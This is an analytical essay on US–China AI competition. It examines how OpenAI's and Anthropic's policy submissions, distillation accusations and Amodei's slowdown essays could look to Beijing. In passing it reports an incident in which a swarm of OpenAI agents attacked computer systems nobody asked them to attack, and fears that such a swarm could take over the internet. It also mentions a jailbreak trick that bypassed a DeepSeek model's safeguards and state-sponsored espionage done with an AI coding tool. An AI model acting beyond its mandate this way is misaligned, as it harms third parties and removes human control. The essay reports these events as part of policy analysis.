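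Chhabra told the senators that leading Chinese laboratories, unlike most major American ones, do not usually publish details of their tests for misaligned behaviour or their safeguards against misuse. He proposed that the United States and its allies develop voluntary standards for trusted AI, starting with system cards. He said one natural result would be a stronger preference for "transparent American AI models" in allied markets. He was presenting system cards partly as a way to win customers away from China. A Chinese official who reads the testimony therefore has a reason to see the disclosures as part of the competition, even though this use of system cards does not make the test results in them any less accurate.

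Chhabra's career also makes it harder to separate the company from the state. Transformer, drawing on reporting by *WIRED*, says he was one of several people behind the 2022 chip controls and served as a technology adviser in the Biden White House. At Anthropic he has continued to argue for a policy he helped create. An observer in Beijing could take this as proof that companies and government are one, although Chhabra also criticised the Biden administration for acting too slowly, and the next administration did not follow his advice on the H200.

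At the Aspen Security Forum in July 2026, he put the American lead at six to nine months. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that he said the lead could have been 12 to 18 months without unauthorised distillation, and that Anthropic called for tighter export controls. The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, published the article within hours, so a Chinese official could have found it without searching American records.

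### What the texts have in common

| Text | Treats China as an adversary | Asks for restrictions on China | Uses China to support a domestic request | Offers China cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehane, for OpenAI, March 2025 | Yes, mainly as the CCP | Yes: chips, AI systems, bans on Huawei | Yes: state laws, copyright, infrastructure, procurement | No |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Yes, in its conclusion | Yes: H20 chips, smuggling | Partly: government testing of models; its energy request refers only to "foreign competitors" | No |
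| Google, March 2025 | No | No; wants "balanced" export controls | Only on patent review | No |
| Chhabra, for Anthropic, December 2025 | Yes, throughout | Yes: chips, chipmaking tools, remote access to computing and models | Yes: faster adoption by the military and intelligence agencies | No |

The last column matters most for reassurance. Google proposed that each developer's home government test its most capable models and that other countries accept the results. This came closest to a system that could include China, but Google described it as work for the United States and "aligned countries". Anthropic has written about cooperation with China in essays and papers for a wider public, but Congress and the White House received the demands for restrictions without the offer of cooperation.

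The requests also differ in how much they reveal about what the United States intends. An official in Beijing could easily attribute OpenAI's use of China as an argument in a copyright dispute to self-interest, and learn little from it. A detailed request to control a particular chip is harder to dismiss that way when it comes from a company that doesn't sell chips, though that company would also benefit from keeping rivals short of computing power.

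### Is DeepSeek state-controlled?

Lehane described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". The only outside evidence he linked to in that passage was Cisco's security test of the model, which does not show who runs the company.

The description looks wrong if control means ownership. In March 2025, DeepSeek was a private company founded and financed by a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. Among the other developers, Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and Transformer reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, has raised about $2 billion from funding rounds and a stock-market listing. Control could also mean that Beijing directs what the companies build, but the evidence for that is weak. Transformer points out that the government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build human-level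 AI would need. The government's main national plan for AI is about spreading applications through the economy.

The claim that DeepSeek is "state-controlled" is much stronger if control means that the state can compel a company to help it. Chhabra argues that Beijing can use laws such as the 2016 Cybersecurity Law and the 2017 National Intelligence Law to force companies to share data and work with the army and intelligence services. The intelligence law does require organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. Lehane likewise warned that the party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models. That possibility is a serious concern for anyone building on those models, but "state-controlled" suggests that the party is already doing this.

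How much this matters also depends on the product. Wiggers (2025) observed in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models* that OpenAI did not make clear whether it was objecting to DeepSeek's online service, its open models or both. Anyone who uses the service gives data to a company subject to Chinese law. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without sending DeepSeek any data, though the model could still contain a hidden flaw.

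OpenAI treats subsidies and legal obligations as proof of state control, and a Chinese reader could apply the same test to OpenAI. In the same submission, Lehane asked the government to pay for custom models trained on classified data, speed up security clearances for frontier laboratories and guarantee demand for computing power. American companies can refuse such work and challenge the government in court, which is an important difference. But by using this test, OpenAI gives Beijing an argument for treating American companies as part of the American state.

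### The case for warning Washington

The companies can reply that they are telling their own government about real dangers, and some of their claims are well supported. China has an announced policy of military-civil fusion, which channels commercial technology to the armed forces, and it has used AI for mass surveillance in Xinjiang. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, the date OpenAI cites, although "determined to overtake us" is OpenAI's own interpretation. When Chhabra told senators that China was behind in key technologies, he was quoting Xi Jinping, who had urged the Politburo that April to "face up to the gap".

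Anthropic also had evidence few others could have supplied. Chhabra testified that in September 2025 the company caught a group using its coding tool for espionage, and judged with high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and the AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Keeping quiet to avoid offending Beijing would have left the next targets less prepared. Chhabra also told the senators that the contest was "between systems of government, not peoples", and expressed regret that Chinese entrepreneurs and consumers lacked access to the best AI.

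Accurate warnings should do little harm to reassurance, because a company that discovers a spying campaign would report it regardless of US intentions. But the companies also told the US government what it should aim for. Chhabra said that the main question for US policy was how to keep China behind in the areas that matter most for AI "for as long as possible". Xi's government could accept every fact in the testimony and still conclude that Anthropic wanted China kept weak. Such statements of purpose seem more likely than anything else in these texts to act as counter-signals.

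### The companies that want looser controls

Much of the American technology industry wanted fewer restrictions on chips. The most heated dispute in early 2025 was over the Diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers and capped the number of advanced chips that many of them could buy. The Biden administration had issued the rule in its last days, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the rule essential to "winning strategic competition with China" and asked the government to strengthen it.

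Nvidia thought the rule would have the opposite of its intended effect. In a statement quoted by Dataconomy, its head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, argued that the rule would restrict mainstream computing that companies, start-ups and universities used for medicine, farming, manufacturing and education. American industries also benefit when other countries build on American technology. The statement opened by calling leadership in computing and software a cornerstone of American influence. If that influence comes from the world using American products, limiting exports gives it away. Transformer quotes Nvidia as calling export controls "misguided", but the company was describing this worldwide rule, not every restriction on China.

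Cloud companies had similar worries. They buy chips to rent out computing around the world, so a cap on a country's chips also limits what they can sell there. Google complained of disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft warns Trump against ‘strategic misstep’ in AI race* (2025), Microsoft warned that customers who could not get enough American technology would look elsewhere, and that the rule would become a "gift" to China's AI sector. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, also opposed stronger controls, according to Transformer. TechNet, another trade association, took a softer line in its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which accepted that export controls play a vital role but asked the administration to review the rule.

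David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued for selling chips to China because he thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. On this view, access to Nvidia's chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Without it, they would buy from Huawei, whose chips would then improve until they competed with Nvidia's everywhere. Export controls would therefore gain the United States a few years, but it would lose a market.

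Chhabra answered that Beijing intends to become self-sufficient whatever Washington does, and will buy American chips only until its own are good enough. He compared this to 5G mobile networks, where, he said, Chinese companies used foreign suppliers to fill gaps in their technology until they could use subsidies to crowd their rivals out. China has since called American chips unsafe and urged its companies to buy domestic ones. Chhabra would predict this, but Nvidia would also predict it of a country that had spent three years under export controls. The two sides disagree about whether the controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency or only made it more urgent, and their submissions don't settle the question.

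Both camps in the industry told Washington that their policy would beat China. One would keep China short of chips, and the other would keep it dependent on American ones. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, summed up the incentive in a comment to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The disagreement is informative to a Chinese official but only mildly comforting, because both policies were promoted as ways to beat China.

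### Who was listening

American lawmakers heard arguments of this kind. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. One recurring theme was what Leach calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests. Industry witnesses cautioned against Chinese-style regulation or stressed the need to preserve the American lead. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party.

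Leach argues that senators took up these ideas after industry laid them out, but the examples do not establish that order. Coons spoke at the first hearing, while the witnesses Leach quotes on China and on the American lead appeared at later ones. The order is also unclear for the Action Plan. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said that many of the finished plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission, though it still called for stricter export controls. But the administration had made dominance its goal before any company sent in a submission.

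There is less evidence from the Chinese side. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released the plan. One Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. A company's submission might have a similar effect, but the anecdote does not show this because the participant was objecting to a government document.

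CGTN (2025), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, covered OpenAI's submission within three days and said Lehane had accused DeepSeek of "intellectual property theft". In the submission, Lehane had complained that DeepSeek's models were too willing to explain to users how to commit such theft, not that DeepSeek had committed it. Anyone who relied on CGTN would have misunderstood the complaint, so the American text is an uncertain guide even to what Chinese audiences believe OpenAI said, and it cannot show what they concluded about the United States.

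## Calls for a democratic lead joined to calls for cooperation with China

Anthropic and OpenAI asked Washington for restrictions on China without proposing any cooperation. In essays and papers for the public, their leaders sometimes ask for both. They connect the two requests by arguing that the United States must hold a large lead in AI before cooperation with China can succeed. If Beijing accepted this reasoning, it could see the advocacy as part of a plan for mutual restraint. Otherwise, it would probably see a plan to win, with the offer of cooperation added for appearance.

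### Coalitions of democracies

In July 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Washington Post* that either the United States and its allies or authoritarian governments would shape AI, and that there was no third option. That October, Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" proposed an "entente" of democracies. Its members would secure their own chip supply, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use military superiority as a threat and a share of AI's benefits as an incentive, until even their worst adversaries were better off giving up the competition.

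In 2025 OpenAI began its own version, OpenAI for Countries, which helps foreign governments build data centres. The company presented the programme as a way to spread democratic AI. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, so the Chinese government could reasonably conclude that "democratic" meant friendly to the United States.

In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described the coalition in more detail. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, deny them to adversaries, agree on safety rules and defend each other with AI. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression. Amodei hoped that the whole world would eventually join. If it did not, he argued, the coalition would still put democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stayed repressive.

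China could join this coalition only by changing how the Communist Party governs at home. That would be much harder for Beijing to concede than a limit on training runs, because surveillance helps keep the party in power. The same essay compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. Amodei was warning democracies not to fall behind, but he was also asking them to keep China behind, so Chinese readers would see their own country as the swordsmen.

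### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, makes the most detailed case for a lead. It describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming economies and armies. In one, the US government has tightened its controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, the US government has left the loopholes open, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese AI has spread around the world along with the Chinese Communist Party's influence.

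Anthropic based its optimism about the first scenario on computing power. It cited an analysis that found Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study estimated that with stricter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The Huawei figures compare the output of two companies, while the 11-fold estimate compares what two countries could use if Washington changed its policy.

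Neither figure shows how far ahead American models would be. The paper put them "at least several months" ahead in May, and Chhabra estimated six to nine months in July, so an enormous advantage in chips had produced a modest lead in models. Anthropic attributed this mismatch to Chinese talent, smuggled chips, computing rented abroad and distillation. Washington can act against the last three, but a lead of 12 to 24 months becomes less realistic the more the mismatch depends on talent.

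The company asked the government to close the loopholes in chip and equipment controls, deter distillation and promote exports of American AI. It also supported talks with Chinese experts on safety, and claimed that they are most likely to succeed when American models are far ahead. The argument for combining a lead with cooperation depends mostly on this claim, but the company offered no historical case or other evidence for it. In the first scenario, the United States has "significant leverage" over Beijing, but the paper doesn't specify what Washington would offer in return for cooperation.

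The Cairo Review criticises the idea, common in Washington, that whoever first reaches something like human-level AI wins. Anthropic avoided that claim, writing that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line and that the United States and China are in a continuing contest for advantage. This is more careful, but it complicates the argument for building a lead before making concessions, because a contest with no end has no obvious point at which the lead is large enough.

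### Jeffrey Ding's objections

About two weeks later, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, disputed seven of the paper's assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Two of his objections were about timing, as he doubted that transformative AI would arrive by 2028 and that the contest therefore depended on the next two years. In January 2025 Amodei had expected such AI in 2026 or 2027, and Ding joked that it is always two years away.

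Ding also rejected Anthropic's claim that a government could deploy new military capabilities "in weeks, not years". His research on more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI is similar, the case for export controls looks weaker, because China would have time to build its own chip industry before a lead in models made much difference to national power.

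The pace of AI progress in 2026 has weakened Ding's doubt about when powerful AI will arrive. AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Amodei reported in September that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. A reader of the newsletter had already complained that Ding dismissed the possibility of such recursive self-improvement. Ding had discussed it briefly, using the example of an OpenAI team whose product contained only AI-written code and whose engineers, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work.

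Ding's doubt about how fast AI spreads has held up better, though how well depends on the use. Anthropic reported that with its Mythos Preview model, Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A small team or an attacker with a strong model can do this kind of work almost at once. But Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that a drone fleet also needs minerals, factories and trained units. The case for urgency is therefore strong for cyberattacks but much weaker for conventional military power.

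Ding also disputes the assumption that China would make better use of AI than the United States if its models were nearly as good. The share of businesses that use cloud computing is half as large in China as in the United States, and Ding argues that Chinese efforts to share technology between civilian and military industry also lag. Anthropic can cite Beijing's national plan for AI adoption and the Chinese army's purchases of DeepSeek models, but neither shows that China as a whole is adopting AI faster than the United States.

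Ding also called the choice between two scenarios false. Even if China kept pace, repression would not necessarily spread around the world, and companies already mix technologies from both countries. The American start-up Perplexity, for example, lets subscribers use a model from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic did describe its scenarios as hypothetical, but it is hard to find a third one in the paper, such as a future in which the two countries have similar AI capabilities and have agreed on limits.

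Ding was more sympathetic to the claim that if a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos first, the party would have had first access to it. Chinese rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might require this, although it is unclear whom they cover. Ding warned that Anthropic's broad language on distillation could hurt American developers. He also questioned whether a company that had paid $1.5 billion to settle a book-piracy case should be accusing others of distillation. That criticism is fair, but it does not show that Anthropic's accusation is false.

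### Amodei's call to slow down

In January 2026, Amodei thought that slowing AI was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) contrasts that position with his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were recursive self-improvement and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

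The essay proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
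3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it, but he was not asking them to stop training models. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

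The essay also asked Washington to preserve the American lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes its request to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Amodei also wanted the government to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. According to Bauschard, he argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, or Chinese projects would overtake them. Amodei agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the world. By endorsing a cabinet member's warning, he made it harder for Beijing to treat the essay as only one company's opinion.

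Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). For OpenAI this was a marked change from its 2025 submission, which treated China only as an opponent. But an endorsement means little until a company gives something up. Among American critics of the plan, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race, while Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, complained that the plan would help Beijing. Leavy's objection suggests why Amodei might have needed the passages on chips to get a hearing in Washington, even if he knew how they would sound in China.

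In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) summarised the third step as American coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. A few weeks later he said he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*), but he doubted that such an agreement would last. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) adds that he preferred other ways of slowing AI worldwide, including national regulation and controls on chip exports. Export controls would directly slow China but not the American companies that already have the chips.

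### Testing the lead-first argument

The lead-first argument is that a lead gives American developers time, that they will use that time to be careful, and that China, once clearly behind, will come to prefer an agreement to a race it is losing.

A lead gives companies extra time for safety work. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and cut their pace by half, while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The lead will last 16 months, during which the Americans will make eight months' worth of progress, which gives them eight extra months. A sharper slowdown would use up the lead sooner and a gentler one would make it last longer, but either way the time gained would equal the size of the lead.

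This arithmetic is the best reason to see the two calls as one plan. The extra year or two Amodei wanted in September is longer than the lead of six to nine months Chhabra described, but matches the 12 to 24 months Anthropic asked for in May. The calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that China's pace does not depend on America's. If Chinese developers stay close partly by distilling American models, as Anthropic says, a slower American frontier would give them less to copy and slow them too.

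However, a company can use a lead to be more cautious only by letting the lead shrink. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, so American developers have not yet used it that way. The May paper shows how to build a lead, and only the September essay proposes using it to slow down.

A longer lead over China would give US developers time to be cautious, but they may not use it that way, because they also compete with each other. A lead over DeepSeek does not protect Anthropic from OpenAI or Google. Amodei recognised this by making coordination among companies in democracies a separate step, and in November he proposed a law that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Without such an agreement or law, companies could use the whole lead to race each other.

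Anthropic argued that a close race with China would also make American companies and regulators less careful. Ding challenges this in the last of the seven objections in ChinAI, citing a mathematical model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues. When each team in the model knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the outcome more dangerous at low levels of capability but safer at higher ones. This one model does not settle the question, and neither does Anthropic's evidence. The company noted that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. It also cited a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests after testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, but they do not show that American developers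 would take fewer if their lead shrank.

A US lead gives China a reason to negotiate, because a government has more reason to accept limits on a race it expects to lose. If the United States gave China equal access to chips before negotiating, it would have less to offer and China would have less to fear from continuing the race. Someone who sincerely wants an agreement might therefore oppose chip sales.

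But a state that is falling behind can also try harder to catch up, or act before the gap becomes permanent. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window", and cites a 2025 report on the danger that Beijing would respond by moving against Taiwan or disrupting American AI development. Patell and Guest's work on fear of American dominance suggests a similar risk. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Amodei never discusses the security dilemma and so helps create the danger he wants to avoid.

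Both predictions can be right, but in different situations. Pressure is more likely to produce an agreement if Beijing thinks the agreement would leave it safe, and more likely to provoke a desperate response if Beijing expects the United States to exploit its lead anyway. The third step of the lead-first argument therefore depends on reassuring Beijing, which becomes harder as the American lead grows.

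### Cooperation without computing power

Some safety cooperation needs very little computing power, which partly answers Lizzi Lee's question, reported by ABC News, about such cooperation under chip restrictions. Governments can report accidents to each other and compare testing methods. In November Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which it did without lifting the chip restrictions. Testing a finished model also takes far less computing power than training one, so a shortage of chips cannot fully explain why so few Chinese developers publish safety results.

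Other kinds of safety work are harder to separate from access to chips. Amodei wrote that studying the dangers of AI on the weak models of 2023 was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". By that reasoning, a policy that keeps Chinese models a year or two behind also keeps Chinese safety researchers from studying the most informative models.

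Verification creates a similar problem. Chips might one day contain features that let outside inspectors check how they are used, which could help monitor a slowdown. Ding points out that tighter controls undermine this kind of cooperation. If China runs its AI on Huawei's chips, any monitoring features would have to come from a Chinese company and satisfy American inspectors. Ding accepts that the controls might be justified despite this drawback, but thinks their supporters should acknowledge it.

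### What terms China would need to see

Calls for pressure on China are compatible with calls for cooperation. Governments regularly negotiate using both, and the two calls would form a coherent bargaining position if the pressure were conditional on something China could do. The companies' proposals describe the pressure in much more detail than the conditions.

| Proposal | What China would have to do | What China would get |
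|---|---|---|
| "Machines of Loving Grace", 2024 | Give up competing with the democracies | A share of AI's benefits |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, 2026 | Meet the coalition's standards, including the rejection of AI-powered repression | Membership, with access to chips and trade |
| *2028*, May 2026 | Not specified | Safety talks, while chip controls get tighter |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September and November 2026 | Join a slowdown that others can verify | A slower American pace, with chip controls still in place |

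The two coalition proposals offer China the most and demand the most in return. The later proposals demand less, but their terms would keep China behind the United States. Amodei promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". This reassures Americans, but China would be agreeing to slow down while staying in second place.

The companies also give two incompatible reasons for export controls. One is that the controls are leverage, in which case Washington should be willing to trade some of them away for verified limits on Chinese AI. The other is that they keep powerful AI from an authoritarian army. In that case no safety agreement would justify lifting them, because China would still have the same government and army. Amodei's phrase about "holding the line" fits the second reason better. An official in Beijing who believed that reason would see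 little point in offering concessions to get the controls lifted.

A more credible offer would name the controls that Washington might ease and the verified steps that China would have to take first. It would limit American developers as well as Chinese ones. It would also cover what the US military may do with the models, since slowing commercial releases would not reassure a government worried about secret military projects. The offer might also have to address access to the technology. In a viral September post, translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that everyone should have open and cheap access to the most advanced AI, and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. This is one researcher's view, not Beijing's, but it suggests that promising safer American models would not resolve every Chinese objection to an American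 lead.

Only the US government could make such an offer, but a company could publicly support one. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, reports that Amodei told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". To act against that reputation, as Nixon did, he could name a chip control he would support lifting in exchange for a verified limit on Chinese training runs. Anthropic would then be giving up some of the protection from Chinese competitors that it now asks for.

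## Accusations that Chinese developers copied American models

In 2026 American developers went beyond warning about China in general and accused named Chinese companies of copying their models by distillation. A true accusation, like an accurate warning about espionage, should reveal little about American intentions. An accusation does more to weaken the reassurance from safety disclosures if the accuser exaggerates, or if the US government adopts the charge and threatens to act on it.

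### The companies' complaints

OpenAI began privately raising concerns soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 it wrote to the House Select Committee on China. *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* (Seetharaman and Arámburo, 2026) reported that the letter accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities" of American laboratories. OpenAI described its evidence more cautiously than that headline suggests, as "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (Defense One, 2026), which leaves open whether the attempts worked.

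On 23 February 2026, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted, according to Anthropic | Evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Account data that led to specific researchers |
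| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Account data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Account and infrastructure data, and timing that fitted MiniMax's public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total. DeepSeek, the target of OpenAI's letter, accounted for less than 1%.

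Anthropic next accused Alibaba, whose laboratory makes the Qwen models, in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren on 10 June. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, the company alleged that almost 25,000 accounts had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, well above the combined total for the other three companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that White House officials also received the accusation. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026) asked how well the company could defend its business against Chinese competitors with Washington's help.

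### Washington takes up the charge

In testimony to the House Select Committee on 16 April, Yusuf Mahmood, who has written on AI for the America First Policy Institute, stated as fact that DeepSeek had used distillation to create R1. He cited OpenAI's letter in his written testimony. Six days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to publish a list of offenders and allow the president to sanction them.

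The White House made the same accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities "principally based in China". He promised that the government would work with American AI companies to identify them, Newsday reported. The memo named no Chinese company. But the next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had named two months earlier. It also sent a formal message to Beijing. China's embassy in Washington called the White House claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

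Kratsios's language was harsher than Anthropic's because it suggested intent. Anthropic had predicted a side effect, writing that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" American safeguards. Kratsios said that distillation let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols", a phrase quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In June a presidential memorandum directed the defence secretary and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to work with companies to stop others from stealing or copying advanced models, Government Executive (2026) reported.

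The most public dispute began after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July. Moonshot claimed that K3 outperformed every rival except Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 (Quartz, 2026). On 22 July the White House alleged that Moonshot had built K3 by improperly using Anthropic's Fable model and Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that possible responses included sanctions and the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Lawfare interpreted the officials' posts as a "strong, coordinated signal" that the government would act against Chinese AI companies.

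The government moved more slowly. *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* (Schwartz) reported that the Commerce Department was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, but that talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List were preliminary. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that, as of October, the government had listed no Chinese developer over distillation.

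On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They also alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, and argued that the widely cited $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's training spending left out the cost of data it had obtained through distillation.

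The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects to the agencies' recommendation that companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them. Customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without being able to tell. The recommendation also makes it harder to separate the company's actions from the state's, since a private company would be secretly degrading its service on the advice of security agencies.

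### Broken terms, gained capability and state involvement

The accusers claim that Chinese developers broke the terms of service, that they gained capability by doing so, and that the Chinese state took part. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. If it identified the users correctly, they broke its rules just by using the model. As the operator of the service, Anthropic could see account details, payments, and the timing and content of requests, so it was in a good position to identify them. It expressed high confidence in each identification and wrote that unnamed industry partners had sometimes seen the same users on their own platforms.

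Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic published totals, short descriptions and one approximate example of a prompt, but not the underlying records. It shared technical details with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. Anthropic has good reason not to publish those details, since they would show the accused how it caught them. But without them, an engineer in Beijing has to take the company's word for who was behind the accounts.

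It is much harder to tell how much capability the Chinese developers gained, because Anthropic could not see what they did with Claude's answers. Anthropic's most revealing evidence concerns MiniMax, which it caught before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently valued the answers, but the switch does not show how much they improved its model.

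Anthropic nevertheless wrote that rapid Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Chhabra's figures in July implied that distillation had shortened the US lead by six to nine months. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues for sanctions but concedes that the debate had so far depended on disclosures by the companies making the accusations, and that the public record did not show how much any one Chinese laboratory relied on distillation. The September advisory was more detailed, but neither CyberScoop nor The Next Web reported how much of its evidence came from the agencies' own intelligence and how much from the companies.

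K3 illustrates the difficulty. On the day of the White House accusation, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models drew on GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The next day, American and British government evaluators reported that K3's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of other frontier models, so if Moonshot copied Fable, it did not copy all of its abilities. Kratsios had made a similar concession about distilled models in general in his April memo.

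Evidence from later in the year suggests that Chinese developers do depend on distillation to some extent. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the crackdown and the chip restrictions both threatened Chinese developers' progress. The crackdown would probably not slow them if they had gained nothing from distillation.

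The claim of state involvement has the least support. The three security agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and CyberScoop summarises their view as tacit encouragement without direction. Anthropic observed DeepSeek using Claude to write inoffensive answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which a company preparing a product for a censored market might do whether or not an official asked. The House bill would require the executive branch to investigate whether foreign governments gave material help, a question that many headlines treated as settled. For example, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes "China-backed actors", but the phrase in Kratsios's memo is "principally based in China", which gives only their location.

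### Anthropic's argument for chip controls

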